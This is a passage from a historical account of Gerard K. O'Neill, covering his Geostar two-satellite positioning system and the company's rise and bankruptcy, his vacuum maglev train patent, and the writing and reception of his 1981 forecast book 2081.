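A position fix starts at the ground station, which sends a timing signal through one of the satellites many times a second. A user's unit normally receives these signals without answering. It becomes active when the user presses a key, a preset time runs out or the station sends it a wake-up message. It then answers the next timing signal with a short burst containing its identification code and any message from the user, and switches its transmitter off. Two satellites relay the burst to the ground.

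The computer measures how long the reply took by each route and subtracts the known parts, such as the trip between the station and the satellites. If the user is at distance a from the first satellite and b from the second, the remaining times correspond to distances of 2a and a + b, from which the computer finds a and b. All the points at those two distances form a circle. An altimeter reading, or a terrain map stored in the computer, gives the user's height and narrows the circle to two points, one on each side of the equator. A service for the United States can ignore the southern one. The station then sends the position to the user's unit, which acknowledges it. O'Neill put the whole process at 0.6 seconds.

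O'Neill estimated a timing error of about 5 billionths of a second when the unit replied and another of the same size when the reply arrived. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is about 7 billionths of a second. Light travels 2.1 metres in that time, but the signal goes out and back, so the error in the distance is half that, or roughly 1 metre. Errors in the satellites' positions and delays in the upper atmosphere would largely cancel, because the system would compare each user's measurements with those from units at fixed, known sites.

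An error in distance can produce a larger error in position. In middle latitudes, O'Neill expected the latitude to be off by a few metres plus about twice the altimeter's error, so an altimeter error of 30 metres would shift an aircraft's calculated position about 60 metres north or south. The method worked badly near the equator, where the two possible points lie close together. Eight kilometres from the equator, the error in latitude would be about 2 kilometres.

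In 1983 O'Neill's company tested the system in the Sierra Nevada, using relays on mountain peaks in place of satellites, and guided a pedestrian to a hidden marker. The test showed that the timing and the calculation worked together over short distances, but not how well the system would work through real satellites with thousands of users sharing a channel. The company's forecasts became more modest. Lepkowski's *Implementation of Geostar's RDSS System* (1990), written on Geostar's behalf, gave an expected accuracy of better than fifty metres.

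The American military was already building the Global Positioning System (GPS). A GPS receiver picks up signals from several satellites, calculates its own position and transmits nothing. Any number of people can use it at once, and a soldier can use it without giving away where he is. O'Neill expected GPS to give civilians an accuracy of only about 100 metres. He stressed that Geostar worked in both directions, so its users could also send messages and a dispatcher could see where every truck was. Geostar's central computer did the calculations, so the users' units could be simple.

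However, GPS signals were free, while customers of Geostar and similar systems would pay for the service as well as the unit. The newsletter *Commercial Space Report* (June 1985) gave the planned price of a unit for these systems as about $500 and expected GPS receivers to cost less than $1,500 by the late 1980s. It advised the private companies to emphasize messages, which GPS could not carry. This was good advice, but another company profited from it more than Geostar did.

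### The company

In March 1983 the newly founded Geostar asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio services, to set aside frequencies for radiodetermination, the official name for a new service that would find positions by radio, and to license Geostar to run it. According to O'Neill, the FCC proposed in September 1984 to make Geostar's technical specifications the standard for everyone. It settled the standards in April 1986 and issued Geostar's licence on 7 August. Omninet, MCCA American Radiodetermination and McCaw Space Technologies had also applied. Lepkowski writes in *Licensing of Future Mobile Satellite Systems* that four companies received licences and only Geostar went ahead.

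Geostar had more trouble getting its equipment into orbit. In 1984 O'Neill told a computer magazine that he expected the company to serve the whole continental United States in 1987. To start early, Geostar put relay packages on communications satellites belonging to GTE, a telephone company. The first package went up on GSTAR II, which Satcat's *GSTAR 2, 16649* lists as launched on 28 March 1986, but the package soon failed. Geostar opened a tracking service in 1987 using Argos satellites in low orbit, and in 1988 it switched to a relay on GTE's Spacenet III. That September GSTAR III went up with two more Geostar relays. A motor misfired and left the satellite in what the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) called an apparently useless orbit. Controllers spent a year moving it into place with its small thrusters, and it entered service in October 1989.

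In the service that Geostar sold from 1988, each vehicle got its position from Loran-C, an existing network of radio transmitters on the ground, and the satellite only relayed the report to the dispatcher, as Lepkowski explained in 1990. Geostar could not use O'Neill's method of finding positions without three satellites of its own, which it planned to have in orbit by 1993 but never launched.

Truckers still found the service useful. The Los Angeles Times' *Future for Trucking Tied to Space* described a driver who carried van parts for General Motors and no longer had to telephone the company every four hours. At the end of 1988 Geostar had 55 clients, 1,025 units in use and orders for 7,500 more, at a price of at least $3,300 each. It expected sales of $12 million that year. Its rival Qualcomm, which had begun selling a tracking and messaging service in June, had only 17 trucking companies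 as customers and charged $4,100 a unit, but it expected sales of $70 million in the year to September 1989. Qualcomm already offered two-way messaging, which Geostar planned to add in January.

By August 1990, Geostar had over 70 customers, according to its *Comments* (1990) to the FCC, and was handling more than 65,000 reports and messages a day. That March, its European partner Locstar had raised its capital to about $118 million and planned to launch two satellites in 1992. Within a year or so, however, Geostar was bankrupt.

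It is not clear exactly why Geostar failed. Carney's *What We Have Made Is Real* quotes a Smithsonian summary that blames conflicts going back to the company's early days, including a dispute between O'Neill and the company over shareholders' proxy votes that led to a lawsuit. The quarrel must have hurt, but Geostar also had a failed relay, a year's delay with GSTAR III and a competitor with much higher expected sales. It had to keep paying for an interim service while it raised money for satellites that would compete with a free signal.

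Carney also quotes a 1991 report in *Satellite News* that Comsat and Iridium, an affiliate of the electronics company Motorola, had bought Geostar's assets at a bankruptcy auction. Tech Monitor put the price of the licences at $50,000. Motorola wanted them for Iridium, a planned network of 77 satellites for mobile telephones, because its own applications were stuck behind those of other companies. The transfer still needed the FCC's approval.

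### Other ventures and Dyson's claim

O'Neill kept starting new projects while Geostar struggled. His book *The Technology Edge* (1983) argued that the United States was losing ground to Japan and other competitors, and identified industries where it could still lead, including robotics, magnetic trains and private aircraft. In a sign of his standing, he was appointed to the National Commission on Space, where he served in 1985 and 1986. The commission's report, *Pioneering the Space Frontier*, recommended settlements on the Moon and Mars, but it came out only months after the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*.

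He also founded O'Neill Communications, which appears in AIP's catalogue entry for his papers, *Gerard K. O'Neill collection, circa 1950-1990*. Dyson describes the company's product, Lawn, as a secure short-range communication system for offices.

In 1991 O'Neill applied for a patent on a train that would run on magnetic forces through a tube with the air pumped out, much like the trains he had imagined in *2081*. He called the system VSE, for velocity, silence and efficiency. Every trip would be non-stop, and the network would switch vehicles between routes much as a telephone exchange connects calls. Dyson wrote that the design would beat airliners by a factor of 5 in speed, 100 in silence and 10 in efficiency. At five times an airliner's speed, about 1,250 metres a second, a curve with a radius of 320 kilometres would push passengers sideways with a force of half their weight. The tubes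 would therefore have to be almost straight, which would make the route expensive.

Dyson blamed money and politics for the failure of some of O'Neill's companies, and claimed that none of O'Neill's inventions failed for technical reasons. The foils of 1956 contradict that claim. As president of the SSI and a friend of O'Neill, Dyson had reasons to be generous. The mass driver and the train have not failed technically, but neither has had a full-scale test.

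Geostar is the best case for Dyson's view. The relay on GSTAR II broke down, but a fault in one piece of equipment did not discredit the method. The company collapsed before it could try the method in orbit. China's first BeiDou navigation satellites, launched from 2000 onward, located users in essentially the way O'Neill had described, using a two-way signal through two satellites and a known height.

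## How O'Neill came to write 2081

Simon and Schuster published *2081: A Hopeful View of the Human Future* in May 1981. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SSI Newsletters* (1981), O'Neill had worked on it for four years, so he began in about 1977, when he was at his most famous. Carney mentions appearances on the *Tonight Show*, *60 Minutes* and the science series *Nova*, packed lectures across the country, and an illustrated paperback of *The High Frontier* in 1978. A publisher had good reason to want another book from him, but nobody seems to have recorded who had the idea or how Simon and Schuster came to commission the book.

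Most of Washington's refusals of O'Neill's plans came after he had started forecasting, so they cannot explain why he began, though they may have made a hundred-year horizon more attractive. In December 1977 Representative Olin Teague introduced a resolution that listed self-sustaining communities in space among the possibilities for the year 2000, but Michaud reports that it never left committee. In the Space Studies Institute's *SSI Newsletters* (1980), O'Neill told supporters that NASA was ending all its funding for mass-driver research at Princeton and MIT, "without rational justification". He still had some support in government when he finished *2081*. The Space Studies Institute's *Subscribers’ Newsletter* (1981) reports that the departing head of NASA had just ordered a plan for using materials from space, and that O'Neill had joined the steering committee.

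In the same newsletter, O'Neill described the book as a prediction, as accurate as scientific and historical research could make it. He explained why he attempted one in a passage of the book reprinted in *Gerard K. O'Neill's 2081 is now an SSI Kindle Book!* (Smith, 2017). He argued that people have a duty to learn what they can about the future because they must choose the actions that will let humanity survive and live better.

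### The quarrel with The Limits to Growth

Later writers add another motive. In 1970 researchers at MIT began a study for the Club of Rome, an association of businessmen, politicians and scientists, and in 1972 they published it as *The Limits to Growth*. They built a computer model of the world in which population, farming, industry, pollution and resource depletion all affected one another. As Michaud summarizes their results, the Earth could not support the growth of the time much beyond 2100, if that long. Turney (2013), in *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, puts the predicted collapse in the middle of the 21st century. According to the study, people could live on Earth indefinitely only if they limited population and production.

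O'Neill told Monte Davis of *Omni* magazine that he had reacted to the report with "dismay and shock". He was upset by its conclusion that people and their children would have to give up hopes of greater freedom and accept a more regulated life. Davis dates the interview to 1979 in *Gerard K. O'Neill on Space Colonies*, but part of it must be later, because O'Neill refers to *2081* and to a chemistry project that started in 1981. O'Neill was explaining why he had begun to advocate space colonies, not why he wrote the book. The report cannot have given him the idea of colonies, since he held his seminar in 1969, but it may have encouraged him to take the idea to the public, which he first did in 1972.

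The historian Patrick McCray develops this connection in *The Visioneers* (2013). His "visioneers" are scientists who pursued new technologies to escape natural limits, and the magazine Distillations calls O'Neill his archetype. Carney, in *Wonders Are Many*, goes further and calls *2081* a sort of reaction to the Club of Rome, nearly a decade late. Her inference is reasonable, because O'Neill reviewed earlier predictions of catastrophe that had not come true and had been answering the report in print since 1974.

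His article of that year was already partly a forecast. He argued in it that nearly all industry could leave the Earth within a century, and that with material from the asteroids the human race could grow to at least 20,000 times its size. In *The High Frontier* he added that by 2150 more people might live in space than on Earth. He answered the MIT group by saying that their model covered only one planet. But the colonies, if built in time, would only postpone the problem. The population was then doubling about every 35 years, and at that rate it would reach O'Neill's new limit in 500 years, after a little over fourteen doublings.

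### How he made the forecast

O'Neill began the book with other people's predictions, from Thomas More's to Arthur C. Clarke's. Jules Verne was a good example of a forecaster who was partly right. His three travellers left for the Moon from Florida and came down in the ocean, as the Apollo astronauts did a century later, but he wrongly expected Civil War veterans to organize and finance the trip.

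O'Neill then chose five developments he thought would shape the next hundred years: computers, automation, space colonies, energy and communications. Bloomfield, who reviewed the book for the National Space Society in 2006, would have added biotechnology. O'Neill knew about DNA and discussed cloning and a cure for ageing, but he kept them out of his main forecast. He seems to have changed his mind, because two years later, in *The Technology Edge*, he included genetic engineering among the six industries he wanted America to develop.

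For each driver, he extended past trends and used physics to check how far they could go. With computers, for example, he expected chips to keep improving but saw that heat would force them to run at very low voltages. He applied the same check to Fox Cluster, an imaginary group of colonies about twice as far from the Sun as Pluto. Sunlight there is about 6,400 times weaker than at Earth, so each square metre of ground would need 6,400 square metres of mirror. O'Neill calculated that the mirror would not have to weigh more than the colony.

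This is plausible. With soil as deep as in his 1974 design, a square metre of colony weighs at least two tons, which allows about 300 grams for each square metre of mirror, while kitchen foil weighs about 45 grams per square metre. The calculation shows that weak sunlight would not prevent people from living beyond Pluto, but it gives no reason to expect anyone there by 2081.

The longest part of O'Neill's method was turning his conclusions into a story, as he had done on a smaller scale with two new colonists in *The High Frontier*. Eric Rawson, a young journalist from Fox Cluster, visits Earth on family business. Quakers founded his colony far from Earth to keep clear of its wars. Rawson sends home dispatches, and after each one O'Neill explains the physics or the trend behind what Rawson has seen. Rawson stays in Honolulu, Pennsylvania, a town that is tropical all winter under layers of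 roof that open in good weather. He crosses the country in a camper driven by a computer and rides a magnetic train through an airless tunnel. Bloomfield gives the train's speed as 800 miles an hour, about a third of the speed O'Neill later hoped to reach with the train he tried to patent.

The story is less cheerful than the book's subtitle. *2081* (Manning, 2013) describes a world in which terrorists have destroyed several African capitals with nuclear weapons, and Rawson narrowly escapes an airport attack that kills 4,000 people. The Soviet Union survives, with a good deal of unofficial capitalism. Only an educated elite seems to work, while much of the population lives on public benefits. O'Neill barely examines how that would affect society. He leaves the institutions of 1981 largely unchanged, which is a strong assumption for a forecast in which most people lose their jobs.

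Putting a forecast into scenes can expose inconsistencies, but it cannot show that the underlying trends will continue. This limitation hurt O'Neill most on energy. He expected nuclear power and satellites to replace fossil fuels, and he dismissed ground-based solar power as unworkable. He wrote that solar cells would have to cover Arizona, New Mexico, Nevada and Utah. Those states cover about 1.1 million square kilometres. Even cells that turned only a tenth of the sunlight into electricity would produce an average of roughly 26 terawatts there, about ten times total American energy use in 1981. He must have assumed either enormous growth in demand or very poor cells. Solar panels have since become about a hundred times cheaper, and they now compete with the satellites he was promoting.

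O'Neill put his least likely subjects in the last part of *2081*, "Wild Cards", which covers human extinction, immortality, antigravity and extrasensory perception. He also imagined a cautious alien civilization, the Primans, whose self-copying robots could watch every planetary system in the galaxy without revealing where the Primans lived. He concluded that a surprise meeting with aliens was very unlikely, since the more advanced side would already know about the other. That conclusion depends heavily on the Primans behaving as he supposed.

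### A million dollars a year

O'Neill predicted that the average American family would have an income of $1 million a year in 2081. How bold this prediction is depends on inflation. The Census Bureau put the median family income in 1981 at about $22,400, which would have to grow 45-fold, or by 3.9% a year, to reach $1 million in a century.

If these are ordinary dollars, with inflation included, the forecast is low. Prices were rising by about 10% a year in 1981, and at that pace inflation alone would have produced million-dollar incomes in forty years. The forecast is extremely high if it is in 1981 dollars, because real income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year over the long run, which would give a family about $160,000.

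By 2023 the median had reached about $100,800. It had grown by 3.6% a year, close to the required rate, but prices had more than tripled, so real growth was only about 0.7% a year. To reach a million 1981 dollars by 2081, incomes would now have to grow by more than 6% a year above inflation. The mean has risen faster than the median because the rich have gained most, but it has still grown far too slowly to reach that figure in time.

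### Computers

O'Neill thought computers were the surest of his five drivers because people and local institutions could adopt them one at a time, whereas space colonies needed a decision by a government or another very large body. His reasoning was sound, and his own experience in Washington supported it. But he greatly underestimated the pace. He expected computers to take a century to reach homes, and Manning notes that the digital cameras in his 2081 hold only a hundred photographs. He did foresee online shopping and expected computers to threaten privacy.

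The household robot in Rawson's story works as a butler and kitchen help, has a face like a panda's, and understands ordinary speech from anyone. O'Neill expected such machines to take a huge amount of programming, partly because he had watched Princeton's library struggle to computerize its operations. He thought an artificial brain was a worthy goal, but expected the computers of 2081 to be much better versions of those he knew, not truly intelligent and creative minds. As of late 2026 this doubt looks mistaken, since AI systems are finding proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for generations.

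### Freedom before peace

O'Neill openly ranked individual freedom above material wealth and safety, and wrote that "after freedom – not before – I put the search for peace." This explains why *The Limits to Growth* offended him so much. A forecaster who put safety first might have accepted a strictly managed planet to avoid collapse.

O'Neill seems to have used "freedom" mainly to mean the absence of dictatorship. At the end of the book he urged readers to guard the free exchange of ideas and to defend free speech for people they disagreed with. He believed new territory would help, and said in a 1988 speech at MIT that dictatorships do not thrive on a frontier. But Russia settled Siberia under the tsars and used it as a place of exile.

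### Reviews and reassessments

John Noble Wilford of the *New York Times* found the book "imagination-stirring", while the critic Charles Nicol thought its technologies unacceptably far-fetched. *Earth in 100 years as seen by a modern Jules Verne*, a July 1981 review in the *Christian Science Monitor*, argued instead that every prediction rested on existing technology and advances within reach. The reviewer most enjoyed Rawson's dispatches and welcomed a hopeful book when gloomy forecasts were in fashion. Nicol and the *Monitor* reviewer were partly judging different things. Little in Rawson's trip breaks a law of physics, but a colony beyond Pluto within a century would require a first colony soon, and in 1981 nobody was funding one.

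A more searching response, *A hopeful view*, appeared in the same newspaper, The Christian Science Monitor, in September 1982. The essayist had ordered the book for its title after reading too much about nuclear war. *A hopeful view* praises O'Neill for imagining a safe future without some kind of world dictatorship, which almost everyone else who tried had ended up with. But O'Neill had quoted Clarke's maxim that anything theoretically possible will happen if people want it enough, and the essayist doubted that they wanted space colonies. Government spending suggested that they did not, and they might prefer to use new technology for pleasures closer to home. O'Neill had no good reply in the book. He argued that computers could spread without a collective decision, which implied that his forecast of colonies was much weaker.

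Forty years after publication, Carney thought *2081* contained some of O'Neill's most inspiring writing, and she singled out its devices for carrying electronic books. She also thought his use of the word "freedom" had troubled critics and helped keep the book from becoming a classic like *The High Frontier*. She wrote that he could hardly have foreseen social media, and that readers could now easily misread his remarks on freedom. Carney writes for the pro-settlement National Space Society, yet she reports that even his most ardent supporters had found the book too optimistic.
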